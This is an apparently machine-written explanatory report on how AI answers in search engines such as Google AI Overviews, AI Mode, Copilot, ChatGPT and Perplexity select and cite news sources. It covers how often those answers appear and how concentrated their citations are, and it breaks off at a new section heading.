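# AI Assistants in Search Engines as Gatekeepers of News: Source Choice, Manipulation and User Trust

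## How an AI assistant inside a search engine works

A search engine keeps an index of web pages and has traditionally answered a query with a ranked list of links to them. Since 2023, the large search companies have also offered answers written in response to the query by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces an answer word by word. On its own, a language model cannot look anything up. MediaPost's *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026) reports on a post in which Google explained that generative models predict a likely sequence of words and do not retrieve facts.

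Search companies work around this by giving the model web documents to read. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation or grounding. Software finds documents that match the user's question, adds them to the prompt (the text that the model receives) and asks the model to write its answer from them. This doesn't change the model itself. The documents stay in the prompt for only one answer, and the system fetches others for the next question.

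A search-integrated assistant is a language model that uses search results to answer questions, while a standalone model answers only from what it learned in training. The difference matters for news because a standalone model's training ended before today's events. Search integration also gives the search company a part in deciding which reports people hear about and the words used to describe them.

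### The products and how people reach them

Google runs two such products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. An AI Overview is a summary that appears unrequested above the other results on the ordinary results page. Google introduced the feature in May 2024. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, cite a company figure of more than 2 billion users and suspect that many of them do not realise a machine wrote the summaries. AI Mode is a conversational interface that replaces the usual list of links with an AI answer and lets the user ask follow-up questions. It began in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers who opted in, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). By May 2026 Google counted more than a billion monthly users, PPC Land (2026) reported. The two products can give different answers and links for the same question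 because they may use different models and techniques, according to Google's *AI features and your website*.

An AI Overview reaches people by default, whereas AI Mode started as something people chose, but the two have become less separate. In May 2026 Google redesigned its search box and merged the two features into what VentureBeat described as a single search flow. Tapping "Show more" on an overview now leads into AI Mode, according to 9to5Google. By late August some overviews on desktop opened fully expanded, with a box labelled "Ask anything" that starts an AI Mode conversation (Kerns, 2026, *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*).

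Not every change has made AI Mode more prominent, though. Steele (2026) reported in *Google spent months pushing AI mode* that a user had found Google Search without AI Mode in a private browser window, apparently as a test. Later in November, Google turned the AI Mode button on its home page into a toggle between standard Search and AI Mode, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*. Because the layout changes, any measurement of who sees AI answers applies only to the layout in use that month.

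Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, is built into its search engine, Bing, and users can send it a query from there. *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025), a report for the research organisation AI Forensics, classes Copilot as embedded in search. The report also points out that Bing uses language models in ways users don't see. Bing has used one to generate descriptions of web pages and another to predict clicks and assess the quality of content, so language models can influence even a plain list of links.

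ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Perplexity, from a company of the same name, are separate sites and apps that a person decides to open. Perplexity searches the web as a matter of course and numbers its citations. ChatGPT searches when its software determines that a question calls for it, or when the user asks. The same product can thus be a search-integrated assistant for one question and a standalone model for the next, and a test of "ChatGPT" means little until one knows whether search was on. (When Çetin and colleagues call ChatGPT a standalone application, they mean that it is a product apart from any search engine.)

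### From question to answer

Suppose a reader types "why are trains cancelled tomorrow" into Google the day before a rail strike. Google has described most of what happens next, mainly in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a guide for site owners. Schwartz (2026) reproduced the guide's main steps in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*.

The system first determines whether to write an answer at all. Google says an overview appears when it adds something to ordinary search and the company's systems have high confidence in its quality. Google has been wary of showing overviews for news. In 2024 it said, "We aim to not show AI Overviews for hard news topics," in a statement carried by 9to5Google. By March 2025 it had softened the wording to say that overviews "may not appear" for current events or breaking stories. Google also tries not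 to show them for subjects with few good web pages. As Xu and colleagues point out, it does not publish the criteria, the thresholds or the list of topics, so outsiders can learn the pattern only by running thousands of queries and counting how often overviews appear. In AI Mode, the user has already asked for an AI answer but may still get a set of links when confidence in a written response is low, according to Google's help page.

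If the system goes ahead, it may turn the one query into several, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. For the strike, it might search for the pay dispute, the train operators affected and the state of the talks. Each of these searches is a small editorial decision about what the story consists of. A search on the pay dispute will bring in different articles from a search on disruption to passengers, and the reader of an overview sees the resulting links but not the searches. The reader's wording can also affect the answer. Google acknowledged in 2025 that AI Mode may answer "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" differently, and questions about a strike are more prone to slanted wording.

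To produce an AI Overview, the system then checks that the ranked results for the original query are relevant and adds pages from the related searches. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* cites a Google engineer who says that retrieval and ranking work in the old style and the overview is built on top of them. A page is eligible only if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show a snippet of it. The site's owner must also not have opted out of Google's AI features through a control that Google began testing in June 2026 and announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

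It is harder to establish how closely the pool of sources matches ordinary search. Xu and colleagues collected overviews in March and April 2026 and found that 29.8% of the domains cited in them did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. They infer that Google draws on a separate source pool with its own priorities. Fan-out alone could produce a similar figure, because an article that ranks first for "rail pay dispute" may not rank at all for "why are trains cancelled tomorrow". Either way, a reader cannot work out from the first page which sources an overview will use. PPC Land also notes that Google has not confirmed whether AI Mode relies on FastSearch, a Google system described in antitrust filings that returns results faster than full ranking but at lower quality.

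The system then selects the text the model will read. Google says that for overviews it passes along "snippets" from the ranked articles. Elsewhere it says, less precisely, that its systems review "the specific information" in the retrieved pages. It does not specify how long the snippets are or how the software chooses them. This could matter a good deal for a news report, because the sentence that qualifies a headline may appear far down the article. Outsiders can compare the finished answer with the full page, but they cannot see which part of the page the model received.

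The model that writes the text is a customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models. Its input includes more than the retrieved pages, since conversations with language models start from hidden instructions written by the company, as Sadeddine and colleagues explain. Çetin and colleagues add that companies also shape the output through their choice of training data, later fine-tuning and output filters. The model also changes often. AI Mode began on Gemini 2.0 and has run since November 2026 on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google also uses for the hardest AI Overview questions, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*. Google made that switch two days into a core update, a broad revision of its search ranking, so anyone who noticed different news sources in the answers that week would have had trouble telling which change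 was responsible.

Google says the model writes its response from the results it found "and then cites and links to the pages that support the information". By that description, a link marks a page that the system has identified as supporting a statement, which may not be the page the statement came from. If a newspaper breaks a story and a dozen others repeat it the same afternoon, the link may go to one of the others. Google also says it checks responses and links before displaying them. In 2025 it maintained that overviews generally do not invent things in the way other language models might, though its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that they "can and will make mistakes".

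Last, the system arranges all this on the page. Links can appear as small icons in the text, grouped cards or a carousel that expands to show site names and article titles. Google says it balances relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources, so the size of a phone screen can affect which newspapers a reader notices. Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search* reports that Google gave news articles more prominence in May 2026, with a carousel in overviews and wider use of a "Highly Cited" label for original reporting.

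Assistants from other companies go through broadly the same sequence, but the people who audit them mostly work from outside. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) studied models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with web search switched on, making no assumptions about how they worked internally. They asked each model for the latest news on a topic and recorded the outlets it linked to. This method can show that two assistants favour different outlets, but not which step produced the preference.

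### From the wire editor to the written answer

Researchers who study this kind of selection call it gatekeeping. The term comes from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who studied how food reaches the family table in the 1940s. Food travels along channels such as the shop and the garden, and at certain points somebody decides whether it goes any further. Lewin remarked that news items travel in a similar way. In 1950, David Manning White applied the idea in a case study of the wire editor of a small American newspaper, whom he called Mr Gates. For a week, the editor kept every agency story he rejected and wrote his reason on it. He rejected about nine-tenths of the copy, often for lack of space, but sometimes because he found a story dull or considered it propaganda.

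Search engines and news aggregators handed much of this work to software. A ranking algorithm seldom removes a story altogether, but Minici and colleagues note that most people do not look beyond the first ten results, so ranking a story fortieth has nearly the same effect as an editor rejecting it. Readers could still compare several outlets on the same page, each under the publisher's own headline. Xu and colleagues describe Google as deciding which sources to show and leaving users to judge which of them deserved their time and trust.

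An assistant that writes a single answer makes some of the choices a reader would otherwise make from a list of search results. It selects the sources, decides which of their facts to repeat, rewords them and attributes the result to an outlet. If two newspapers disagree about who walked out of the pay talks, a ranked list shows both headlines. The assistant may report both accounts, merge them, or follow one and omit the other, which leaves the reader with no sign of the disagreement. Google acknowledged in 2025 that AI Mode's responses may reflect an imbalance when most web content on a topic takes one side, and that its comparisons may make two things look equivalent when they are not. Editors know both problems well, but Mr Gates could tell White why he had rejected a story, whereas nobody outside the company can ask an assistant why it passed over an article.

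Media scholars have applied the concept of gatekeeping to AI assistants with little change. In *AI chatbot accountability in the age of algorithmic gatekeeping*, Kuai, Brantner and colleagues (2025) asked Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in five languages and found marked differences between the languages in accuracy, use of sources and attribution. Unlike a newspaper's front page, which is the same for every reader on a given day, Copilot's selection varied with the language of the question. Minici and colleagues use the term "agentic editorial policies" for consistent patterns in the outlets an assistant surfaces. Training data, ranking and hidden instructions can together produce such a pattern without anyone at the company having intended it.

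### Standalone and search-integrated models compared

Retrieval changes both the quality and the risks of an AI answer. The differences below follow from how systems with and without retrieval work, but how much each difference matters in practice can only be determined by measuring it.

The most obvious difference between a standalone model and a search-integrated assistant is how recent their information can be. A standalone model has no information about a strike that a union called this morning, and it may describe last year's strike instead. A search-integrated assistant can use today's report if Google or Microsoft has already indexed the page and retrieval selects it over an older one with a similar headline. The section on accuracy covers how badly the same models do on news with search switched off.

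Retrieval also changes who can alter the material behind an answer, and how fast. To influence a standalone model, someone has to get text into its training data and wait for the company to train and release another model, which usually takes months. Even then, a few pages may have little effect among billions. With search, a single new page can affect answers as soon as the search engine has indexed it and ranks it well enough to use. Google says it can take from several days to several months to revisit a page, depending on how often its systems expect the page to need refreshing. This helps honest publishers, because a newspaper's correction of a false report can reach the answer without any retraining. It also lets people plant pages to steer the answer, and the main defence against this is the search engine's ranking and spam filters.

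A search-integrated assistant can link to the pages it retrieved, whereas a standalone model has no retrieved pages and may invent references if a user presses for them. *Explaining grounding* (Rijo, 2026) describes a grounded answer as one that comes with a record of the passages behind it, the searches that found them and the part of the answer each passage supports. A reader can check a claim against a linked page in a minute or so. However, a link can also make a claim look credible when the page does not support it, and a reader who never opens the link cannot tell. The benefit of visible sources therefore depends on how often the citations are right and how often readers check them.

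The products also differ in whether people see them by default. People who use a standalone chatbot have chosen to open it and know roughly what it is, while an AI Overview appears to people who came to search. This difference comes from where the company puts the answer, not from retrieval. Perplexity also retrieves pages for its answers, but it still has to attract its own users. The same error rate is a more serious problem at the top of the world's most widely used search page than in an app with few users, even if the model is the same.

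News sites let search engines copy and index their articles because the search engines sent readers back. Sadeddine and colleagues see no such exchange between publishers and the companies that provide language models. A search-integrated assistant can summarise this morning's edition of a newspaper at the moment when a reader would otherwise have clicked on the article. A standalone model cannot do this, though it may have learned from the newspaper's archive. The search-integrated assistant does offer a link, and Google contends that people who click through from a page with an overview tend to spend longer on the site. Publishers and Google dispute whether that makes up for the people who no longer click.

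## When AI answers appear and how many people get news from them

Estimates of how often Google shows an AI Overview range from about one search in seven to two in three. Much of the spread comes from which searches the researchers ran.

The highest figure comes from *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), which ran the same 11,372 English-language queries in October and November 2024 and again in late August and early September 2025. In the United States, Google showed AI overviews for 42% of the queries the first time and 67% the second. Since the queries had not changed, Aral and colleagues attribute the rise to Google's policies or technology rather than to people's search habits. A further round in October and November 2025 added 236 countries to the original seven. Google was showing overviews in 229 of the 243, up from seven a year earlier. Most of the 229 had rates between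 55% and 70%, but Iceland's was 7.4%. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba were among the countries with no overviews.

A fixed list of queries is good for measuring change, but the share that produces an overview depends on which queries are on the list. Nearly nine in ten of these queries came from three research collections: Google's Natural Questions, Microsoft's MS MARCO and a set of questions from the website Quora. Two-thirds of the list were questions, the type of search most likely to produce an overview. In the seven countries that had overviews in both years, 74% of questions produced one in 2025, compared with 45% of statements and 15% of searches for a particular website. The list also provides little evidence about news, because none of its seven topic groups covers news or politics.

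Xu and colleagues instead tested what Americans were searching for at the time. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected queries from Google Trends, a public page that lists popular and fast-rising searches, and ran each one in a browser with no history. Only 13.7% of the 55,393 queries produced an overview. Half of the queries were about sport. Two-word queries made up 41% of the sample, and just 3.4% of them produced an overview. Fewer than 8% of the queries began with a question word, but 64.7% of those produced an overview, compared with 9.5% of the rest. The rate was 84.3% for "how", 73.4% for "why" and 47.9% for "who". Other things being equal, a reader who types "why are trains cancelled tomorrow" is far more likely to get an overview than one who types "rail strike".

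Phrasing appears to account for more than half of the gap between 13.7% and 67%. If two-thirds of the trending queries had been questions, as in the fixed list, and the rates for questions and other queries had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 46% instead of 13.7%. Subject matter probably explains much of the rest, since someone who searches for two football teams usually wants the score. The calculation is approximate because Xu and colleagues identified questions by their first word, while Aral and colleagues had a language model classify them.

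Neither study weighted its queries by how many people typed them, so neither figure is the share of ordinary searches that produce an overview. A browser experiment with real users, covered in the section on visits to news sites, found overviews on about 42% of searches, which matches the American figure for 2024 only by coincidence. *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries* (Tobitt, July 2026) cites an estimate from Semrush, a search data company, that overviews appear on 47% of all Google results pages. Both figures fall between the two academic ones, as expected if people ask some questions but also type a lot of names and keywords.

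### Breaking news

Overviews are less common on news searches, though the figures come mainly from companies that sell search data to publishers. An early study by one of them, NewzDash, covered more than 10,000 trending news keywords over nine weeks and found overviews on 3.9% of searches, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Overviews Appear In 3.9% Of Trending News Searches, Study Finds*. NewsDashboard, which tracked 42,539 American results pages in its Top Stories category in 2025, found them on 11.8%. The two studies used different keywords, so the difference does not show a trend. For a few terms, including "parole erik menendez" and "cdc officer", more than 85% of the pages had an overview, far above either overall figure.

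Google has deliberately kept AI Overviews away from breaking news. At a news event in May 2025, it said they are "purposefully not triggered for hard news queries", as Briefly's *Google AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often* reports, citing Search Engine Roundtable. The restriction depends more on the query than on the subject. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual survey, the Digital News Report, illustrates this with British searches about the Iran war. Google showed overviews for searches about the background, but for searches about the latest developments it showed Top Stories, its carousel of news articles, instead.

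The restriction also used to ease some time after a story broke, when overviews would begin to appear. By March 2026 this delay seemed to be shrinking. Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026) gave two examples, searches about the baseball pitcher Gerrit Cole and the carmaker Rivian, in which an overview had pushed Top Stories down the page. These were one writer's observations. Overviews appeared in only 5.4% of searches for breaking news and major headlines, according to NewzDash figures published five days later in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026).

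In May 2026, Google announced in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* that AI Overviews for some questions about developing topics would give a little context followed by a prominent carousel of links. The carousels began to appear in June. When Tobitt searched for "Burnham social care" on 30 July, the overview had an introductory sentence above articles from the BBC, the Guardian and Caring Times. This was still an AI Overview, but the reader got most of the news from publishers' own headlines.

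*Top Stories in AI Overviews* (Shehata, 2026), by the founder of NewzDash, examined trending-news results that included Top Stories. The carousel appeared inside the overview in 15.5% of American cases and 17.5% of British ones, and in its usual separate box in the rest. These percentages exclude news searches without Top Stories, so they do not give the share of all news searches that produce an overview. The table shows the American figures alongside the overview rates from March.

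| News category | Searches with an AI Overview, March 2026 | Top Stories results with the carousel inside the overview, US, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 60.5% | 1.5% |
| Technology | 38.2% | 18.3% |
| Business | 36.6% | 17.5% |
| Entertainment | 24.2% | 35.1% |
| Sports | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| World | 16.9% | 31.8% |
| National | 14.4% | 20.8% |
| Breaking news and major headlines | 5.4% | 11.2% |

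In July, at least 11.2% of the American breaking-news results with Top Stories had an overview, about twice the March rate for breaking news. For world news the minimum was 31.8%, also nearly double. These figures are minimums because they count only the overviews that had a carousel inside them. The March and July samples differ, so this is weak evidence of growth, but it fits Tobitt's view that Google is increasingly using overviews to summarise breaking news. Shehata does not know why the categories differ so much, but suggests freshness, sensitivity and the supply of sources as possible reasons.

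The new layout spread to AI Mode in August, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Also Gains Link Carousels For Developing Topics* (2026) reported. In mid-October Google said it would extend the carousel worldwide, prioritize sites users have marked as preferred, and more often place links higher in AI answers, according to Geo News' *Google expands visibility of news links in AI-powered search results* (2026). By late 2026, then, American and British results pages no longer divided neatly into Top Stories for breaking news and overviews for everything else.

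### Politics and elections

Xu and colleagues also found low rates on political subjects: 7.5% for politics and 9.6% for law and government. They take this as a sign that Google exercises editorial discretion it does not disclose. That is plausible, because Google has said it is cautious on sensitive topics, but the rates alone don't establish it. Rates were also low for subjects that are not especially sensitive, such as sport (9.8%) and beauty and fashion (3.5%), while health, where a wrong answer can do real harm, reached 26.6%. A category full of short queries naming politicians would have a low rate even if Google treated politics like any other subject. A better test would compare political and non-political queries with the same wording and length.

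AI answers about politics were easy to find in the weeks before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were becoming more open to questions about the midterms. Google's search products answered some too. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers to common voter questions about 63 closely fought races. The answers came from seven sources, including AI Overviews and AI Mode.

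Whether someone got an answer could still depend on which Google product they opened. On 28 October, AI Mode would not say who had won the 2020 presidential election and referred the user to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission. Katz (2026) reported in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* that Google's separate Gemini chatbot named Joe Biden. Google told the technology site Ars Technica that AI Mode checks election answers against news coverage, Associated Press results or historical records, and that there had been "a technical gap with 2020". Molloy (2026) reported in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that AI Mode was naming Biden again by that evening. Counts of missing answers cannot distinguish a deliberate restriction from a fault, so a researcher who had tested AI Mode that afternoon might have recorded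 a policy of not answering questions about the 2020 election.

### How many people use AI for news

Most estimates of how many people get news from AI come from surveys. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report, 10% of respondents across all the countries surveyed said they used an AI chatbot for news at least once a week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Far more people use AI in general. An earlier study that the institute cites found that weekly use of generative AI in six countries rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025.

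Chatbot news users are younger and more interested in news than average. In the youngest age group, 17% used chatbots for news every week, compared with 5% in the oldest, although growth was fastest among people aged 25 to 34. Weekly use was 19% among people who were extremely interested in news and 7% among those who were not very interested. It was also above average on the far left (16%) and the far right (15%), which the institute attributes partly to greater interest in news. Most of these people use chatbots in addition to plenty of other news, which makes the 1% figure less surprising.

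Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, where people already rely more on platforms for news. Across 45 markets, the most common use of chatbots for news was asking a follow-up question about a story, at 42% of users. About a third used them to get the latest news (35%), summarise it (34%) or judge whether a source was reliable (33%), and 30% wanted help understanding a story. Getting the latest news was the most common use in Taiwan and South Korea, where many people are used to news aggregators, while summaries were the most common in Britain and Canada. Checking sources ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, which score poorly for press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in the news is low.

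Of people who used chatbots for news, 42% said they wanted more depth or explanation, and 39% said AI was faster than other ways of getting news. A third used chatbots to translate stories into their own language. Much of this use comes after the person has heard the news somewhere else. In those cases, the chatbot still shapes how they understand the story, but an editor has decided that it was worth reporting.

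All these figures leave out a large group, the people who read AI overviews in search results. The Reuters Institute asked about what it calls standalone chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which can search the web but are separate from search engines. Someone who looks up the Iran war on Google and reads the overview would probably tell a survey that they used a search engine. The institute accepts that AI summaries may already be affecting the answers of people who use search for news. According to Google's documentation in March 2026, overviews were available in every country in the survey except France. That includes Turkey, where Aral and colleagues had found none the previous autumn.

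Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on a survey of 5,153 American adults conducted in August 2025, a few days before Aral and colleagues ran their second round of queries. Some 65% said they came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, including 45% who said they did so often or extremely often. Another 17% said they rarely or never saw them, and 13% were not sure.

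The age gap was even wider than for chatbots. Among adults under 30, 62% saw summaries often, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. So did 57% of college graduates, compared with 38% of people with less education. Since the summaries appear by default, older people are not avoiding them as they might avoid ChatGPT. They may search less or phrase their searches differently, but some probably see the summaries without recognising them. If so, Pew's figures understate exposure most for the people least familiar with AI.

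Neither survey measured how many people see news in AI summaries. Subtracting 10% from 65% would not give that number, because Pew Research Center asked about every kind of search in one country, while the Reuters Institute asked about news in dozens. The number could easily be larger than the number who use chatbots for news, because many more people get news through search engines, and even a small share of their searches would add up to many readers.

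## Which news sources the assistants choose

When an AI assistant answers a question about the news, the search system retrieves a set of pages and the assistant cites some of them. The assistant cannot cite an article that the search misses, however good it is. If a search on a rail strike returns twenty articles and the answer links to four, the other sixteen may still have influenced the wording, but the reader cannot tell.

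Most researchers count the citations shown on screen, which measures the two selections together. They compare these citations with different baselines, such as the first page of ordinary search results or the traffic that outlets already get. Much of the disagreement about whether AI search narrows or widens the choice of sources comes from this difference in baselines.

### How far AI answers and ordinary results overlap

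An AI answer usually links to fewer pages than a results page does. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search products with Google and Bing in July and August 2025. The AI answers linked to 4.3 pages on average, while ordinary results linked to 10.3. Gemini gave no links in 38% of its answers, and Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, gave none in 82%. AI Overviews include more links, with a median of eight in the sample that Xu and colleagues collected in spring 2026.

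The links also go to different sites. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared the sites that Google's AI Overviews, Google's ordinary results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model with its search tool on, linked to. It used 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google around 2018. For each pair of systems, the researchers took the 100 domains that each linked to most and divided the number on both lists by the number on either. AI Overviews and ordinary results scored 68%, meaning they shared about 81 of the 100 domains. GPT-4o-mini scored 24% against AI Overviews and 25% against ordinary results, or about 40 shared domains in each case.

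Huang and colleagues compared the favourite sites across all questions, which gave the score of 68%. Xu and colleagues compared the two lists for the same query and found that nearly 30% of the domains in overviews are missing from the first page. Both findings can hold because Google can rely on the same large sites for overviews and search results and still choose different ones for a given question. In the data from Xu and colleagues, only 25% of the domains cited in an average overview were among the top five results, so a newspaper that ranks first may be missing from the answer displayed above it.

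The three systems also favoured different kinds of site. News outlets received 7.2% of the citations from GPT with search, compared with 2.4% in overviews and 1.7% in ordinary results. Social media and forums received 0.1% from GPT with search, 8.5% in overviews and 13.4% in ordinary results. Few of the questions were about current events, so these figures show general tendencies rather than how the systems choose among newspapers.

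Huang and colleagues also measured how much each cited page contributed to the answer. They split a sample of answers into single facts and used a second model to estimate whether each cited page supported them. Social media and forum pages supported 22 percentage points less of an overview than the other pages cited alongside them, while Wikipedia supported 5 points more than average. An overview can therefore cite Reddit but use little of its content. Pages with a negative tone were 14 points below average, which could matter for news because so many stories are about bad events. Short pages also scored lower, but mostly because the method gave long pages more chances to match a fact. That gap nearly disappeared when the researchers averaged over each page.

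Answers also sounded more confident with search. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% less common when GPT used search, and 60% less common in overviews than in GPT's answers without search. The study did not test whether the added confidence was justified.

### Measuring concentration

To say whether a few outlets dominate, researchers need a single number for how unevenly citations fall. The most common is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition regulators use to assess mergers. It is the sum of the squared shares:

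HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If ten outlets each receive a tenth of the citations, each contributes 0.1², or 0.01, and the index is 0.10. If one outlet receives 55% and the other nine receive 5% each, the large outlet contributes 0.55², or 0.3025, the nine small ones together contribute 9 × 0.05², or 0.0225, and the index is 0.325. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of outlets, which is ten in the first case and about three in the second. This means the citations in the second case are about as concentrated as if three outlets shared them equally. Regulators usually square percentages instead of fractions, which gives index values of 1,000 and 3,250.

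The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) adds up the squares of each outlet's share of citations, so the largest outlets count most and the smallest hardly at all. Some studies use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when every cited outlet gets the same number of citations, towards 1, when a few get nearly all of them. The two measures can disagree, because adding hundreds of outlets with one citation each barely changes the HHI but raises the Gini coefficient.

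### A few outlets receive most of the news citations

The largest set of news citations from real conversations comes from AI Search Arena, a site where people ask two AI search models the same question and choose the better answer. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations collected there between March and May 2025 from 12 models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Only 9% of the citations led to news outlets.

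OpenAI's models relied heavily on two news agencies. Reuters received 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. The top 20 outlets together received 67.3% of news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. Based on the published shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, is about 0.08 for OpenAI's models, the same as if twelve outlets shared the citations equally. For the other two companies' models, it can't be much above 0.01, which is equivalent to at least 80 equally cited outlets.

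Perplexity's models had a higher Gini coefficient than Google's, 0.77 against 0.69, which makes their citations look more unequally spread across news outlets. But they also showed readers a wider range of outlets, citing 1,430 compared with 881 for Google's models. Many of the extra outlets appeared only once or twice.

Models from the same company favored largely the same news outlets, while those from different companies had little overlap. Google's models most often cited indiatimes.com, and Perplexity's most often cited the BBC. A reader who switches from an OpenAI model to Perplexity will probably see different outlets.

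Assistants can differ widely in the news sources they cite, even within one country. *Revealed* (2026), from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a London think tank, reports on a British test of 100 news queries that produced more than 2,500 links. The Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers and 53% of Gemini's. The BBC, the country's most used news source, appeared in none of the answers from either assistant. It did appear in 36% of Perplexity's answers and 52.5% of AI Overviews, which, like Gemini, are a Google product. ChatGPT cited the Telegraph in 4% of its answers and the Daily Mail in none. IPPR attributes the pattern partly to licensing deals and to publishers blocking AI companies' crawlers.

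The test was small. Google produced an overview for only 61 of the queries, and a single round of questions cannot show how stable the choices are. Each percentage is the share of answers in which an outlet appeared. A typical answer had about seven links, so the Guardian's share of all ChatGPT's links was probably much lower than 58%.

In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, the media scholar Nielsen used this test to calculate a concentration index (HHI) for each tool from the shares of its ten most-cited brands. All four tools were more concentrated than any route to online news in Britain in 2017, including search, social media and going directly to a news site. Nielsen notes that the figures are not directly comparable, since most of the older ones came from tracking real people and the newer ones came from prompts. Real users also ask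 about far more than 100 things, including local stories and niche interests, which would spread citations more widely.

A much larger comparison covers 77 countries. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, set the AI citations of each country's news outlets against the traffic that the same outlets received. In the median country, the HHI of citations was higher than that of traffic for all five systems:

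| System | HHI of citations divided by HHI of traffic | After grouping outlets by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

The most-cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries, so the assistants did not simply favour the most popular outlets. The assistants' rankings of outlets agreed with one another much more closely than a shared preference for popular sites would explain. They may have similar training data or similar criteria for what makes a source authoritative.

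Carragher also estimated what would happen if every organic Google search went through an AI Overview and readers' attention followed the citations. The American news market, measured by owner, would become 33% more concentrated, more than three times the effect of Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. The scenario is extreme, because most people who read an overview do not click on its links. The citation counts also come from questions in English, weighted towards the United States. In a country where most outlets publish in another language, English questions could make citations look concentrated because there are few English pages to cite. An answer with four links will also usually look more concentrated than the browsing of millions of people.

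### The case that AI search widens the choice

There is a good argument, however, that AI assistants can make readers aware of more outlets. Many people open only one result of an ordinary search. An AI system that uses query fan-out can read pages from far down several lists of results and name half a dozen outlets in a paragraph. A reader who would have clicked on the first headline about a rail strike may at least see that a local paper and a trade magazine covered it.

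Zhang and colleagues provide the broadest support for this. Across 55,936 queries, 37% of the domains they collected appeared only in AI answers, 38% appeared in both AI answers and ordinary results, and about a quarter appeared only in Google or Bing results. All six AI products also had lower Gini coefficients than the two search engines, meaning their citations were spread more evenly across domains. All except ChatGPT cited sites with a lower median popularity than those Google returned.

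Some of this follows from the study's design, since six systems together will find more sites than two, even if none of the six searches more widely. Only Gemini and Grok differed significantly from both search engines in concentration, and those two gave the fewest links. Bing's results also linked to less popular sites than ChatGPT, AI Mode or Perplexity did, so the difference in popularity is mainly with Google.

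Xu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by checking each Google overview against the ordinary results beneath it. The five most common sites received 20.0% of the links in overviews but 39.1% of those in ordinary results. More than half of the sites cited in overviews appeared only once in 40 days. Part of the difference comes from social platforms, which supplied 41.4% of the ordinary links but only 14.2% of those in overviews. Facebook counts as one site however many people post there, so replacing Facebook posts with articles from ten newspapers makes the list look much less concentrated, although the newspapers do become more visible.

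Aral and colleagues found the opposite with their fixed list of queries. Overviews linked more often than ordinary results to the world's 1,000 most visited sites and less often to obscure ones. The text of overviews was also less varied, partly because the researchers compared sentences within one answer, which are written to fit together, with snippets from unrelated pages.

All three comparisons covered more than news. Overviews may cite many more recipe sites, schools and companies than ordinary results do, while still relying on the same few newspapers. The studies of news by Yang, IPPR and Carragher all point to heavy concentration, but none compares the news in AI answers with the news in ordinary results for the same questions.

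Two assistants may report the same facts but send readers to different publishers, which matters more to the publishers than to the readers. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), which compared AI overviews on Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu, argues for measuring the similarity of answers separately from the similarity of sources.

### Domestic and foreign news

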